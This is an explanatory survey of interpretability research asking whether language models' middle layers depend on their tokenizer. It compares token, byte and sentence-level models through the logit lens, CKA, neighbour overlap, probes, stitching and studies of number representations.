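# Byte-Level and Sentence-Level Language Models as Tests of Tokenizer Dependence

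## Tokens, bytes and sentence vectors, and what changing the unit can test

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. A procedure first cuts the text into units, usually tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reported that all the leading models still used tokens. Fewer models use other units. Some read and write bytes, the numbers in which computers store text. Others merge runs of bytes into longer patches, and a few predict one list of numbers for each sentence.

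Engineers built byte-level and sentence-level models mostly for practical reasons, such as better spelling or fairer treatment of languages other than English. The models can also help answer an open question: whether the computation in the middle of a language model depends on its tokens or works on meanings that would be the same with any input unit. This is very hard to find out from a single token-based model, but researchers can compare that model with one trained without tokens.

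### One sentence, four kinds of unit

A tokenizer is the procedure that cuts text into tokens. Developers fix it before the model's training begins, typically by running a merging algorithm over a large sample of text. The algorithm starts from single bytes or characters, joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size, usually between 30,000 and 300,000 items. Common words get their own token, and rare words are split into several. The model receives only each token's index number, and the number for "cats" doesn't show that the word contains a "c".

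Here is a short sentence in each of the four units:

| Unit | "The cats slept." | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Token | `The` / ` cats` / ` slept` / `.` | 4 |
| Byte | 84 104 101 32 99 97 116 115 32 115 108 101 112 116 46 | 15 |
| Patch | `The ` / `cats ` / `slept.` | 3 |
| Sentence vector | (0.02, −0.11, 0.37, …) | 1 |

The token and patch rows are only examples, since another tokenizer might well split "slept" in two, and the numbers in the last row are invented. The byte row is the exact encoding in UTF-8, the standard for text on the web. UTF-8 uses one byte for each unaccented English letter, space and full stop, so fifteen characters take fifteen bytes. An "é" takes two bytes and most Chinese characters take three.

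Byte-level models do without a vocabulary of words and word pieces, but they still rely on a fixed encoding, UTF-8. Papers often loosely call these models "tokenizer-free", though Minixhofer and colleagues point out that it is more correct to regard UTF-8 as the tokenizer and the 256 possible byte values as its vocabulary. UTF-8 was also designed mainly with the Latin script in mind, so text in other scripts produces longer sequences.

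Byte sequences are on average at least four times as long as token sequences for the same text, so byte-level models commonly group bytes into patches. A small local encoder turns the bytes of each patch into one vector (a list of numbers), a large core network processes the patch vectors, and a small local decoder turns the results back into bytes. Patches are not drawn from a fixed list. Their boundaries may follow a fixed rule or be learned during training, and they may differ from one text to the next.

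A sentence vector has the same length whether the sentence has three words or thirty. A model built on such vectors predicts the next sentence's vector, and a separate decoder converts that vector into words.

### Prediction, layers and hidden states

Token-based models learn by next-token prediction. Given the text so far, the network produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To generate text, software picks a token from those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again. A byte-level model does the same one byte at a time, with 256 candidates at each step, so it needs fifteen steps for the sentence about the cats, while a token model needs four.

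Between input and output lies a stack of layers. A lookup table first turns each token into a vector, and every layer then adds something to the vector at each position. In the notation of Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, the vector at position *i* after layer *j* is

$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

where $f_j$ is the computation that layer *j* performs on this position and all earlier ones. The vector $h_i^{(j)}$ is a hidden state. In the largest version of Llama 2, a model family from Meta, there are 80 layers and each hidden state has 8,192 numbers. After the last layer the network compares the hidden state with a table that holds one vector per vocabulary item, the unembedding matrix. The better the match, the higher the item's score, and a standard function called softmax converts the scores into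 probabilities.

The network uses the vocabulary in two places, the lookup table and the unembedding matrix. The layers between them contain no list of words.

### Two views of the middle, and a third

On the token-space view, the middle layers nevertheless organise their computation around vocabulary items. The argument starts from the equation above, in which each layer only adds to a vector that must end up near the right row of the unembedding matrix, and training optimises only next-token prediction. A network trained this way might well represent its intermediate results as mixtures of candidate words, which successive layers refine.

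On the semantic-space view, a model's first layers convert tokens into meanings, the middle layers work on those meanings, and the last layers convert the result back into tokens. The evidence comes largely from translated sentences. *LASA* (2026), a safety study of multilingual models, reports that hidden states cluster by language in the early layers, by meaning in the middle, and by language again near the end. *An approach to identify the most semantically informative deep representations* (Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues, 2025) found much the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. It used a score that is 0 when the arrangement of sentences in one language fully predicts the arrangement in the other, and 1 when it predicts nothing. For English and Spanish, the score fell to about 0.2 between 40% and 90% of the network's depth, then rose sharply in the last layers.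 German and Hungarian shared much less, with a score that never fell below 0.5.

Translations are a mild test because both sentences pass through the same network, with the same weights and vocabulary, and some of the similarity may come from that. Changing the unit is a harsher test, and the two views lead to different predictions about it. Suppose researchers train one model on tokens and another on bytes, using the same texts. If vocabulary items organise the middle layers, the byte-level model has no such items to organise its own, and the two networks should differ in every layer. If meanings organise the middle layers, the differences should be confined to the first and last layers, where the models convert bytes or tokens into meanings and back. To test this, researchers need a way to compare hidden states across models that divide text differently, which is a problem in itself.

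An intermediate possibility, which may be the most plausible of the three, is that the middle layers might need units of roughly word size, but these could come from any tokenizer or from none. Token models already seem to do some regrouping, since *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) locates the assembly of split words in the first 6–30% of layers. On this view, a byte-level model should resemble a token model only after it has built word-like groups, and a model whose core never handles anything smaller than a sentence should have trouble.

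### The logit lens

Much of the existing evidence about the middle layers comes from a technique called the logit lens, which dates from 2020. Normally only the final hidden state meets the unembedding matrix. The logit lens applies that last step early, to the hidden state after some middle layer:

$$p_{\text{lens}}(\cdot \mid h) = \text{softmax}(O\,h)$$

Here *O* is the unembedding matrix and *h* is the hidden state from a middle layer. The output is a probability for every vocabulary item, and the most probable item is roughly the one nearest to the hidden state. This can work because every layer adds to the same vector, so middle and final states tend to share a coordinate system.

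Wendler and colleagues used the lens on Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English. One of their prompts listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, "fleur", with no translation. The final layer correctly ranked the Chinese character for "flower" first. At earlier layers, the lens showed the English word "flower", although the prompt contained no English. In the 80-layer model, the lens showed nothing in particular up to layer 40, then English ranked first in layers 41 to 70 and Chinese in the last ten.

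Wendler and colleagues proposed that the middle layers work in a "concept space" that lies closer to English words than to Chinese ones because English dominated the training. They favored this explanation over translation into English and back because most of each hidden state lies in directions the lens cannot detect. They measured how much of each hidden state points toward the vocabulary vectors, on a scale where a typical vocabulary vector would score 100%. The figure stayed around 20% up to layer 70 and rose to 30% only when Chinese overtook English.

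The lens has other weaknesses. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found it unreliable on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where it failed to extract plausible predictions. It also returns only vocabulary items, whatever a hidden state contains.

### The semantic hub study

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest use of the lens for this question. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that a central region of the brain combines information from the separate senses. Wu and colleagues proposed that language models similarly have a shared space in their middle layers, where inputs with similar meanings lie close together whatever their language or format. They also proposed that the model's dominant language "scaffolds" this space.

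They began with 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences. In four models, the hidden states of a sentence and its translation were more alike than those of unrelated sentences, but only in the middle layers. They then used the lens to compare, at every layer, the probability of the actual next Chinese token with that of its English translation as Llama 3 read Chinese Wikipedia text. For a Chinese sentence that begins "This paper is so hard to", for instance, the hypothesis predicts that the middle-layer states will be closer to the English "write" than to the Chinese word for it. In the early layers, neither token was more probable than chance. After layer 17, the English token was clearly more probable than the Chinese one, and it remained so until layer 31 of 32. In Baichuan 2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, the hidden states were closest to Chinese tokens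 while it processed English.

Llama 3's hidden states for arithmetic expressions and computer code also often lay nearest to English words. Wu and colleagues ran their systematic code tests on the older Llama 2. At 6,923 commas inside Python lists, such as `[1.0, 2.0,`, the middle layers gave the English word "and" a higher probability than the token that followed. Python does not allow "and" there, but an English speaker reading the list aloud would say it. In function calls, the middle states tended to lie nearer to the name of the argument's role ("start", "end") than to the required value, even though the role's name was usually absent from the text.

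A pattern like this could be a by-product of training that the model doesn't use, so Wu and colleagues also changed the hidden states directly. They took 159 Python calls of the form `range(end)`, subtracted the vocabulary vector for "end" from the one for "start", and added the scaled difference to the hidden state at layer 17. With the best scaling, Llama 2 switched to the two-argument form `range(0, end)` in 67% of cases. In Chameleon, a model that takes both images and text, they replaced the hidden states of a coloured area with vectors made from colour words. At the best layer, the model named the new colour, and still named the untouched colour correctly, more than 80% of the time.

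Their attempt to steer the mood of Spanish and Chinese text with the English words "Good" and "Bad" is much less convincing, although they call it consistently successful. Steering Spanish text toward the negative lowered its average sentiment score from 0.143 to 0.139, a change much smaller than the variation of about 0.026 between runs. The Python and colour experiments are the main evidence for the causal claim.

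### Why both views can claim the result

These results are what we would expect if the middle layers work with vocabulary items, as the token-space view holds. The middle states lie near vocabulary items, and those items make sense. The Python intervention is stronger evidence, because it used only raw rows of the unembedding matrix and they affected the computation at layer 17.

The semantic-space reading is supported by the fact that these items fit their contexts only in meaning, since a Chinese sentence would not continue with the token "write", nor a Python list with "and". This suggests that the vocabulary item is a label the lens attaches to something else. BLOOM, which was trained on a fairly balanced mix of languages, also supports this reading, because translated sentences lay close together in its middle layers even though the lens mostly returned symbols without clear meaning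 there. The symbols prove little because the lens is known to fail on BLOOM, but the closeness of the translations does not depend on the lens.

Later work has sharpened the dispute but not settled it. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared first in the middle layers. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2, the least multilingual of the four, and 41% in Aya 23, the most multilingual. Nouns and verbs showed this pattern much more often than grammatical words. Steering vectors made from English text also worked better than vectors made from the output language, so Schut and colleagues concluded that the space is English-centred and not universal. However, this does not establish that it is a token space, because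 a space of meanings learned mostly from English text would also lean toward English.

Other findings point in the opposite direction. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026), a model was given a music clip and an English prompt, and the lens returned the word for "music" in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian at once. The paper interprets this as a sign of one language-neutral concept, though five separate vocabulary items active together would produce the same result. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) suggests that some of the English in the middle layers has little to do with content. In its English-to-Norwegian case, the probability of English function words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. The paper attributes this to a default toward English and other well-represented languages in Latin script, which appears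 before the model shifts to the target language.

In a token-trained model, a common word such as "water" has both a meaning and a vector in the vocabulary, and training has linked the two closely. When a hidden state lies near that vector, we can't tell whether it is there because of the word's meaning or because the word is in the vocabulary.

A byte-level model separates them. Its output table has 256 rows, and none of them stands for water. The lens could return at most the letter "w" from its middle layers. If the model's hidden states still group texts about water as a token model's do, a vocabulary entry cannot be the reason. Images provide a partial test, since an image patch is not a word either, but the models in the hub study still wrote their answers in text tokens, and many models of that kind are built from a text model.

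The alternative designs do not all test the same thing. A flat byte model runs every layer at every byte and has no built-in vocabulary or grouping, so any word-like groups in its middle layers would be learned. In a patch model, the architecture supplies the grouping, often at about word size. A match with token models would then count against the token-space view, but it would not distinguish the semantic-space view from the intermediate one. A sentence-vector model removes words from the core network entirely, so it is the natural place to look for problems if the core needs word-sized units.

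A mismatch would be harder to interpret than a match. A byte-level model usually differs from the nearest token model in size and training data, and it uses more computation per word because it takes more steps to process each one. Any of these differences could cause a mismatch in the middle layers.

### Bits per byte and CUTE

Two measurements recur in nearly all work on these models. The first, bits per byte, is a way to compare prediction loss between models whose units differ. The loss on a single unit is the number of bits that its probability is worth: a unit to which the model gave probability 1/2 costs one bit, and one at 1/16 costs four. Loss per token would be useless for the comparison, because a token covers more text than a byte. Bits per byte therefore adds up the loss over the whole text and divides by the text's length in bytes:

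$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total loss in bits}}{\text{bytes}} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \text{average bits per token}$$

If a token model's losses on the four tokens of "The cats slept." are 4, 8, 6 and 2 bits, its total loss is 20 bits over 15 bytes, or 1.33 bits per byte (lower is better). A byte-level model whose losses on the 15 bytes also add up to 20 bits gets the same score.

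*Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although many papers describe it as independent. If an untrained byte-level model gives every vocabulary item the same probability, it scores exactly 8 bits per byte. An untrained token model that does the same with 32,000 items uses about 15 bits per token, which comes to 4 bits per byte for the four tokens above. On English web text, the score favours a vocabulary of around 24,000 items. Schaeffer and Koyejo also compared trained models that differed only in their tokenizer and what follows from it, and found that bits per byte was only weakly related to results on four standard benchmarks. A small gap in bits per byte between a byte-level and a token-based model is therefore weak evidence about what either has learned.

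The second measurement is CUTE (Character-level Understanding of Tokens Evaluation), a benchmark of spelling and text manipulation (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024). It tests whether a model can spell out a word, decide whether a word contains a given letter, pick the more similarly spelled of two words, and insert, delete, replace or swap letters. In typical items given in *StochasTok* (2025), adding "b" after every "e" in "there" produces "thebreb", and "apply" is closer in spelling to "happy" than "glad" is. Most tasks also have a word-level version, such as deleting every "the" from a sentence. These versions show whether a model that fails on letters understood the instruction.

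Edman and colleagues (2024) tested token-based models with 7 to 132 billion parameters. Nearly all of them could spell words out, but they often could not use the spelling in other tasks. On the insertion task, one model scored 72.8 percentage points lower with letters than with words. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained matched pairs of token-based and byte-level models with 200 million to 3 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the token-based models scored between 70% and 81% on Edman and colleagues' benchmark, while the byte-level models all scored above 99%.

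That is a large difference between models that differ mainly in their unit, but it does little to support the token-space view, because CUTE mostly tests whether the letters of the input are still available when the model writes its output. A byte-level model could carry the letters past middle layers that work entirely on meanings, and both views allow that.

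## How to compare hidden states across models that divide text differently

A byte-level model produces more hidden states than a token-based model for the same text. For "The cats slept." a token model produces four hidden states at each layer and a byte-level model produces fifteen. Every method for comparing the two models starts from a list of paired states, so researchers first have to decide which of the fifteen go with which of the four, and their choice can change the result.

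### Matching positions

Models that divide text differently are hard to compare because they produce different numbers of hidden states for the same text. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) arranges each set of hidden states in a table with one row per text position and one column per number in the state. The rows must stand for the same positions in the same order, but the tables can have different widths. Researchers can therefore compare a model with 2,048 numbers per state to one with 8,192.

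Many studies avoid the problem by choosing models that divide text the same way. *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) uses two models that share a tokenizer, so each position in one corresponds to the same position in the other. Positions in a byte-level model and a token-level model don't match in this way, and there are three main options for comparing them.

One option is to take the byte model's state at the last byte of each word. Language models read from left to right, so the state at the "c" of "cats" cannot reflect the letters after it, while the state at the "s" can reflect the whole word. Wang and colleagues found some support for this choice in a byte-level model with 1 billion parameters, whose middle layers drew mostly on positions near the ends of words when it copied a string. However, this choice biases the comparison because the two models have different things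 to predict next. After "cats", the token model predicts a whole new token, whereas the byte model predicts one byte, which might be a space or continue the word. The states may differ for that reason alone. Using the state at the space after the word makes the two tasks more similar, but the byte model has then received a character that the token model has not.

Averaging the states over all the bytes of a word avoids having to choose one position, but it makes the comparison depend partly on spelling. After the same preceding text, "cats" and "cars" have identical states at "c" and "a" because the model has received the same input so far. Half the states in each average are therefore the same in every layer, whatever the words mean. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) reports another problem with averages,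 found in token-based models. Almost any two words, even random pairs, had a similarity of about 1.000 because the state at the first position was so large that it dominated the average. Leaving out that position solved the problem.

The last option is to compare one state per sentence or prompt. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) used the state at the final token of each prompt. Using one state per text removes the need to match smaller units within it, and is the only option for models that work on sentence vectors. It also discards most of the evidence, since two models could represent a sentence's overall meaning similarly but process its words differently.

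### Linear CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap

Even with the rows matched, the numbers in two models' hidden states are not directly comparable, because each model develops its own coordinate system during training. The seventeenth number in one model has no particular relation to the seventeenth in another. The usual measures instead compare which inputs have similar states within each model and which have different ones.

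Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) is the most common. Let *X* be the table of states from one model and *Y* the table from the other, after subtracting each column's average. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ means squaring every entry of a table, adding the squares and taking the square root. The top of the fraction is large when columns of *X* and *Y* rise and fall together across the inputs, and the bottom keeps the score between 0 and 1. Rotating all of a model's states, or multiplying them by a constant, leaves the score unchanged.

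Here is an invented example with four words, a token model with one number per state, and two byte models with two numbers per state:

| Word | Token model | Byte model A | Byte model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 4) |
| dog | 1 | (2, −1) | (2, −4) |
| car | −1 | (−2, 1) | (−2, 4) |
| van | −1 | (−2, −1) | (−2, −4) |

In the byte models, the first number separates animals from vehicles and the second separates words that begin with "ca" from the others. All columns already average zero. For byte model A, the entries of $Y^{\top}X$ are 8 and 0, so the top of the fraction is 64. $X^{\top}X$ is 4, and $Y^{\top}Y$ has 16 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is $\sqrt{16^2+4^2}\approx 16.5$. The score is 64 / (4 × 16.5), or 0.97. For byte model B, the diagonal of $Y^{\top}Y$ is 16 and 64, so the bottom of the fraction grows to 4 × 66 and the score falls to 0.24.

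Byte model B separates animals from vehicles exactly as well as A does. Its score is lower only because spelling takes up more of its hidden state. This is a realistic concern for byte-level models. *Word-Level Representation From Bytes For Language Modeling* (2022) reports that the word vectors built from bytes for "live" and "liver" were very close together. A low CKA between a byte model and a token model is therefore weak evidence that they represent meaning differently.

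High CKA scores also need careful interpretation. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) notes that CKA does not identify which features two models share. The score can also be high when they share none. If each state has *d* numbers and there are *n* inputs, two unrelated sets of random states score roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 4,096 numbers and 200 inputs, that is about 0.95. This happens because random states in so many dimensions are all about equally far apart, so both sets have nearly the same pattern of distances.

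Nearest-neighbour overlap is less prone to this. For each input, researchers list the *k* inputs with the most similar states in each model, count how many appear on both lists, and average:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^{X}(i)\cap N_k^{Y}(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N_k^{X}(i)$ is the list of the *k* nearest neighbours of input *i* in the first model. With *k* = 1, the nearest neighbour of "cat" is "dog" in the token model and in byte model A, and the overlap across all four words is 1. In byte model B the nearest neighbour of "cat" is "car", and the overlap is 0. This measure is therefore also sensitive to how much of the state represents spelling. Its advantages are that unrelated states score close to chance, about *k*/(*n* − 1), and that a few enormous values cannot inflate it.

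Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, point out that the overlap depends on the number of inputs. They prefer a related score that measures how highly an input's nearest neighbours in one model rank among its neighbours in the other. Acevedo and colleagues applied this score to translated sentences.

### Linear probes and stitching

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from the hidden states, such as whether a word names an animal. In the invented example, it would succeed completely on all three models because it can ignore the spelling number. When a similarity score is low, a probe can still find shared information that makes up only a small part of the state.

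However, a successful probe only shows that the hidden states contain the information. Usama and Chang tested whether models use what a probe can read. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether its answer to a problem would be correct, then applied the probe to other models, where it was right 66% of the time. When they removed from the hidden states the directions that the probe relied on, only 1.5% of answers changed, or 5.5% in a test on more problems. They concluded that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it. The probe was weak, though, since always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time.

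Stitching tests use more directly. Researchers run the first layers of one model, pass the result through a small trained converter, and feed it into the remaining layers of another. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe the result as a chain of functions. For an input *x*, the combined model computes

$$F(x)=g_{>k}\bigl(h(f_{\le k}(x))\bigr)$$

where $f_{\le k}$ stands for the first *k* layers of model *f*, $g_{>k}$ for the layers of model *g* after its *k*-th, and *h* for the converter, usually a linear map plus a constant. If *F* performs well, the states of *f* contain what the later layers of *g* need. The converter has to stay simple for this to mean much, because a powerful one could do part of the work itself. Between bytes and tokens it would also have to merge or split positions, as Bolmo does when it puts byte-level outer parts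 around a token model's core.

Stitching results so far are mixed even in easier cases. Kotama and colleagues connected RWKV, a recurrent network, to Pythia, a Transformer (the architecture of most language models). The combined model, with 5 layers from Pythia followed by 27 from RWKV, answered multiple-choice questions about as accurately as RWKV alone, but it was much worse at predicting Wikipedia text, which was outside the converter's training data. Kotama and colleagues say these results do not show a shared general space of meanings.

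Cárdenas Piepereit trained converters between three pairs of token models. The right question could be picked out of 20 from a converted state in 45–50% of cases, compared with 5% by chance. But inserting the converted states into the second model while it was generating text moved the output toward the right question in only one of the three pairs, in 23.3% of 30 trials, compared with none in the control condition. States that look alike by one measure may therefore be of little use to another network.

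### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The expectation that separately trained models will converge comes largely from "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" by Huh and colleagues. They hypothesize that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are coming to represent the world in the same way, and that they are approaching a statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of one scene, and a good enough model of either would have to recover the scene.

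Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more benchmark tasks arranged images more similarly to one another. They then took Wikipedia images with their captions, gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and measured the nearest-neighbour overlap between the two. The better a language model predicted text, measured in bits per byte, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the images. Each image–caption pair supplied one row, so the comparison didn't require matching words with parts of a picture.

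"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different models come to represent data in similar ways. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for models to differ. Larger networks can represent more functions, so two of them are more likely to reach the same best solution, if there is one. Finally, networks tend to settle on simple solutions, which further narrows the range of solutions they reach.

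Huh and colleagues acknowledge that convergence may be limited when inputs carry different information. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour. This limit doesn't apply to bytes and tokens, because a standard tokenizer's cuts are reversible and so the tokens of a sentence carry the same information as its bytes. If models of pictures and models of captions converge, byte-level and token-based models should converge even more, and a clear failure to do so would be a serious problem for the hypothesis.

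The strength of the original evidence depends on the measure. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), better models look more alike only when compared by nearest-neighbour overlap. Doshi and colleagues report that Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, similarly found that measures of local neighbourhoods support the hypothesis, but measures of overall arrangement such as CKA give it limited support. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes the same work to mean that some of the apparent convergence may come from chance correlations, which become more numerous as the space of possible correlations grows. The *d*/(*n* + *d*) effect is an example. Larger models usually have wider hidden states, so their CKA scores would tend to rise with size even if their representations were not converging.

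### Similarity in the middle layers, and in untrained models

Usama and Chang measured CKA for all 91 pairs among 14 token-based models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models came from several developers and had different vocabularies. On 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, the score was 0.000 at the embedding layer (the lookup table), 0.944 in the middle layers and 0.917 in the deep ones. They attribute the zero to the different vocabularies and conclude that the similarity comes from what the later layers have learned. These results are very close to what the semantic-space view predicts.

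I would not put much weight on the score of zero at the embedding layer. A state there depends only on its own token, and Usama and Chang used the last token of each prompt. If every prompt ended with the same word or punctuation mark, all the states in a model would be identical, and subtracting their average would turn them into zeros. The score would then be zero even for two models with the same vocabulary. Different vocabularies alone should not lower the score to zero, because prompts with the same last word would still have identical states within each model.

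Usama and Chang ran the same comparison on untrained networks of the same designs, with random weights. The untrained models scored higher for similarity than the trained ones, at 0.864 against 0.612. Their nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher, at 0.592 against 0.435. Usama and Chang infer that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared architecture, and that training mostly makes them less similar.

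The width of the hidden states could account for much of the untrained CKA score, since random states with 4,096 numbers each give about 0.84 on 800 inputs. It cannot account for the neighbour overlap of 0.592, because unrelated states would score below 0.01 with five neighbours. The overlap is more likely due to even a random network preserving some information about its input. Two prompts that share many words tend to have similar states in any network, trained or not. The same would happen with a byte model and a token model, so a similarity score between them means little without the score of an untrained pair.

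Cárdenas Piepereit also compared trained and untrained models, but only for one pair, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5. CKA was again far higher without training (0.81–0.82) than with it (0.013–0.015), but nearest-neighbour overlap was lower without training (0.05–0.06) than with it (0.18–0.30). Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the trained models' low CKA to a few very large values in the hidden states, which dominate the score much as the spelling number did for byte model B.

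The two studies disagree about neighbour overlap, possibly because they used different inputs. Usama and Chang used whole problems, which can share a lot of wording. Cárdenas Piepereit used pairs of related concepts with dissimilar spellings, so an untrained network had little similarity in spelling to preserve. Inputs that are close in meaning but not in spelling would be better for comparing bytes and tokens.

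Usama and Chang's models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), so high similarity didn't correspond to good performance. Mathematics showed the opposite pattern.

### A theory based on shared grammars

Doshi and colleagues offer an explanation for why similarity should peak in the middle layers. They assume that a sentence has a hidden tree, with abstract content at the top and vocabulary and local grammar at the bottom. In this tree, translations share the top and differ lower down.

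The test of this idea used pairs of invented languages. Each sentence starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces it with two symbols, further rules replace each of those with two more, and after four rounds there are 16 visible words. The two languages in a pair share the rules for the early rounds but use different rules and symbols in the later ones.

For sentences built this way, an exact method called belief propagation predicts the next word as well as possible. It works up the tree from the visible words, calculating the probability of each hidden symbol at every level, and then works back down to the next word. A tree with *L* levels takes 2*L* − 1 steps, or seven for these languages. The early and late steps handle symbols that belong to one language, and only the middle steps handle shared symbols. If a network's layers perform these steps in order, the hidden states for a sentence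 and its translation will be most alike in the middle layers.

Eight-layer transformers trained on the invented languages showed this peak. It was higher when the languages shared more levels, and it appeared only when the network had enough training data to learn the rules up to the shared part of the tree. The peak also appeared between two networks trained separately, one on each language. This result matters most for byte-level models.

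Doshi and colleagues studied invented languages, but their argument extends fairly naturally to bytes and tokens. Spelling would add a level at the bottom of the tree. A byte-level model would have to process that level first and return to it at the end, so its resemblance to a token model should start later in the network and end earlier. This is only an extrapolation, and real text is more ambiguous than the invented languages. In those languages, each pair of lower symbols has exactly one possible parent, whereas a real string of letters such as "bank" can have several meanings.

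The theory also distinguishes two kinds of similarity. Models share neighbourhoods when the same inputs lie close together in both, and they share coordinates when the same information lies along the same directions, so that a probe trained on one works unchanged on the other. When Doshi and colleagues trained one network on both languages but never mixed them within a sentence, it developed shared neighbourhoods but no substantial sharing of coordinates, however much data they used. Shared coordinates appeared once they replaced some phrases with their equivalents in the other language, and halving the replacement rate roughly doubled the data required.

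A byte model and a token model trained separately don't share a coordinate system. If a probe trained on one failed on the other, that would not be evidence against shared meanings. The fair tests are to compute neighbour scores, train a new probe for each model, or stitch the models together with a trained converter.

Doshi and colleagues also propose a way to reduce the influence of surface detail. They subtract from each layer's states whatever a linear formula can predict from the previous layer's, which leaves mostly what the layer has newly computed. In Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, this made the states for English sentences and their Romanian or Polish translations more similar across most layers. The method might also help with byte-level models, because it would remove most of the spelling information that a model merely carries from layer to layer.

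### Periodic patterns in number vectors

A study of numbers shows how models can look alike without having learned the same thing. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, examined the vectors that models store for the numbers 0 to 999, each of which is a single token in Llama 3's vocabulary. They searched for repeating patterns with a Fourier transform:

$$F_\nu=\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}v(n)\,e^{-2\pi i\nu n}$$

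Here *v*(*n*) is the vector for the number *n*, *N* is 1,000, and a large $F_\nu$ at $\nu = 1/10$ means that the vectors partly repeat every ten numbers. Peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every model they examined, including Transformers, recurrent networks and GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014. The peaks also appeared in raw counts of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

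Fu and colleagues then trained linear probes to read a number's last digit, which is its remainder after division by 10. They report the results as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect accuracy. Among models with roughly 200 to 300 million parameters trained on the same text, a Transformer reached 85, or about 87% correct answers. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, stayed at chance, although its peak at period 10 was larger than the Transformer's. The two models were trained with different algorithms, but the Transformer still reached 72 when trained with the LSTM's algorithm.

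A simple construction from their proof shows how this can happen. Suppose each number's vector is a single value:

$$v(n)=A\cdot(n \bmod 10)+B\cdot\lfloor n/10\rfloor$$

With *A* = 5 and *B* = 0.03, all numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38 and all those ending in 8 lie between 40 and 43, so a probe can separate them easily. With *B* = 31, the number 47 is at 159, 48 is at 164 and 57 is at 190, so the last digits are interleaved along the whole line and no linear probe does much better than guessing. The peak at period 10 is equally high in both cases because its height depends on the average position of the numbers with each last digit, while the probe's accuracy also depends on how widely those numbers are spread.

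Changing the training text had a similar effect. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in it with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies, the peaks remained but the probe fell to chance. When they kept realistic sequences of numbers but moved them into unrelated texts, kappa fell from 85 to 29. Changing the LSTM's architecture so that each layer added to the previous layer's output, as Transformer layers do, raised its kappa from chance to 39.

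The addition experiments compared two tokenizers, using Transformers trained from scratch on sums of numbers with up to six digits. One tokenizer cut long numbers into groups of three digits, and the other gave most numbers a token of their own. Only the model with three-digit tokens developed the periodic patterns and the readable remainders.

Fu and colleagues explain this by what each output token requires. With three-digit tokens, each part of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, plus any carry:

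$$c_i=(a_i+b_i+\gamma_i)\bmod 1000$$

where *a* and *b* are the matching parts of the two numbers and γ is the carry, 0 or 1. Since 1,000 is 2³ × 5³, this favours vectors organised by remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. A model with one token per number never has to solve such a problem. The size of the vocabulary may also play a part, because a tokenizer with a separate token for most six-digit numbers needs hundreds of thousands of them, and the model sees each one much less often.

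This is good evidence that the choice of token can determine what a model learns, which supports the token-space view. The evidence is limited because the models learned only arithmetic and the probes read the vocabulary vectors rather than the middle layers. In a separate test on ordinary pretrained models, Fu and colleagues probed the middle layers, using numbers of up to six digits that the tokenizer had split. The probes recovered the remainder modulo 10 almost perfectly (a score of 99 for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters) but did no better than chance on the remainder modulo 7.

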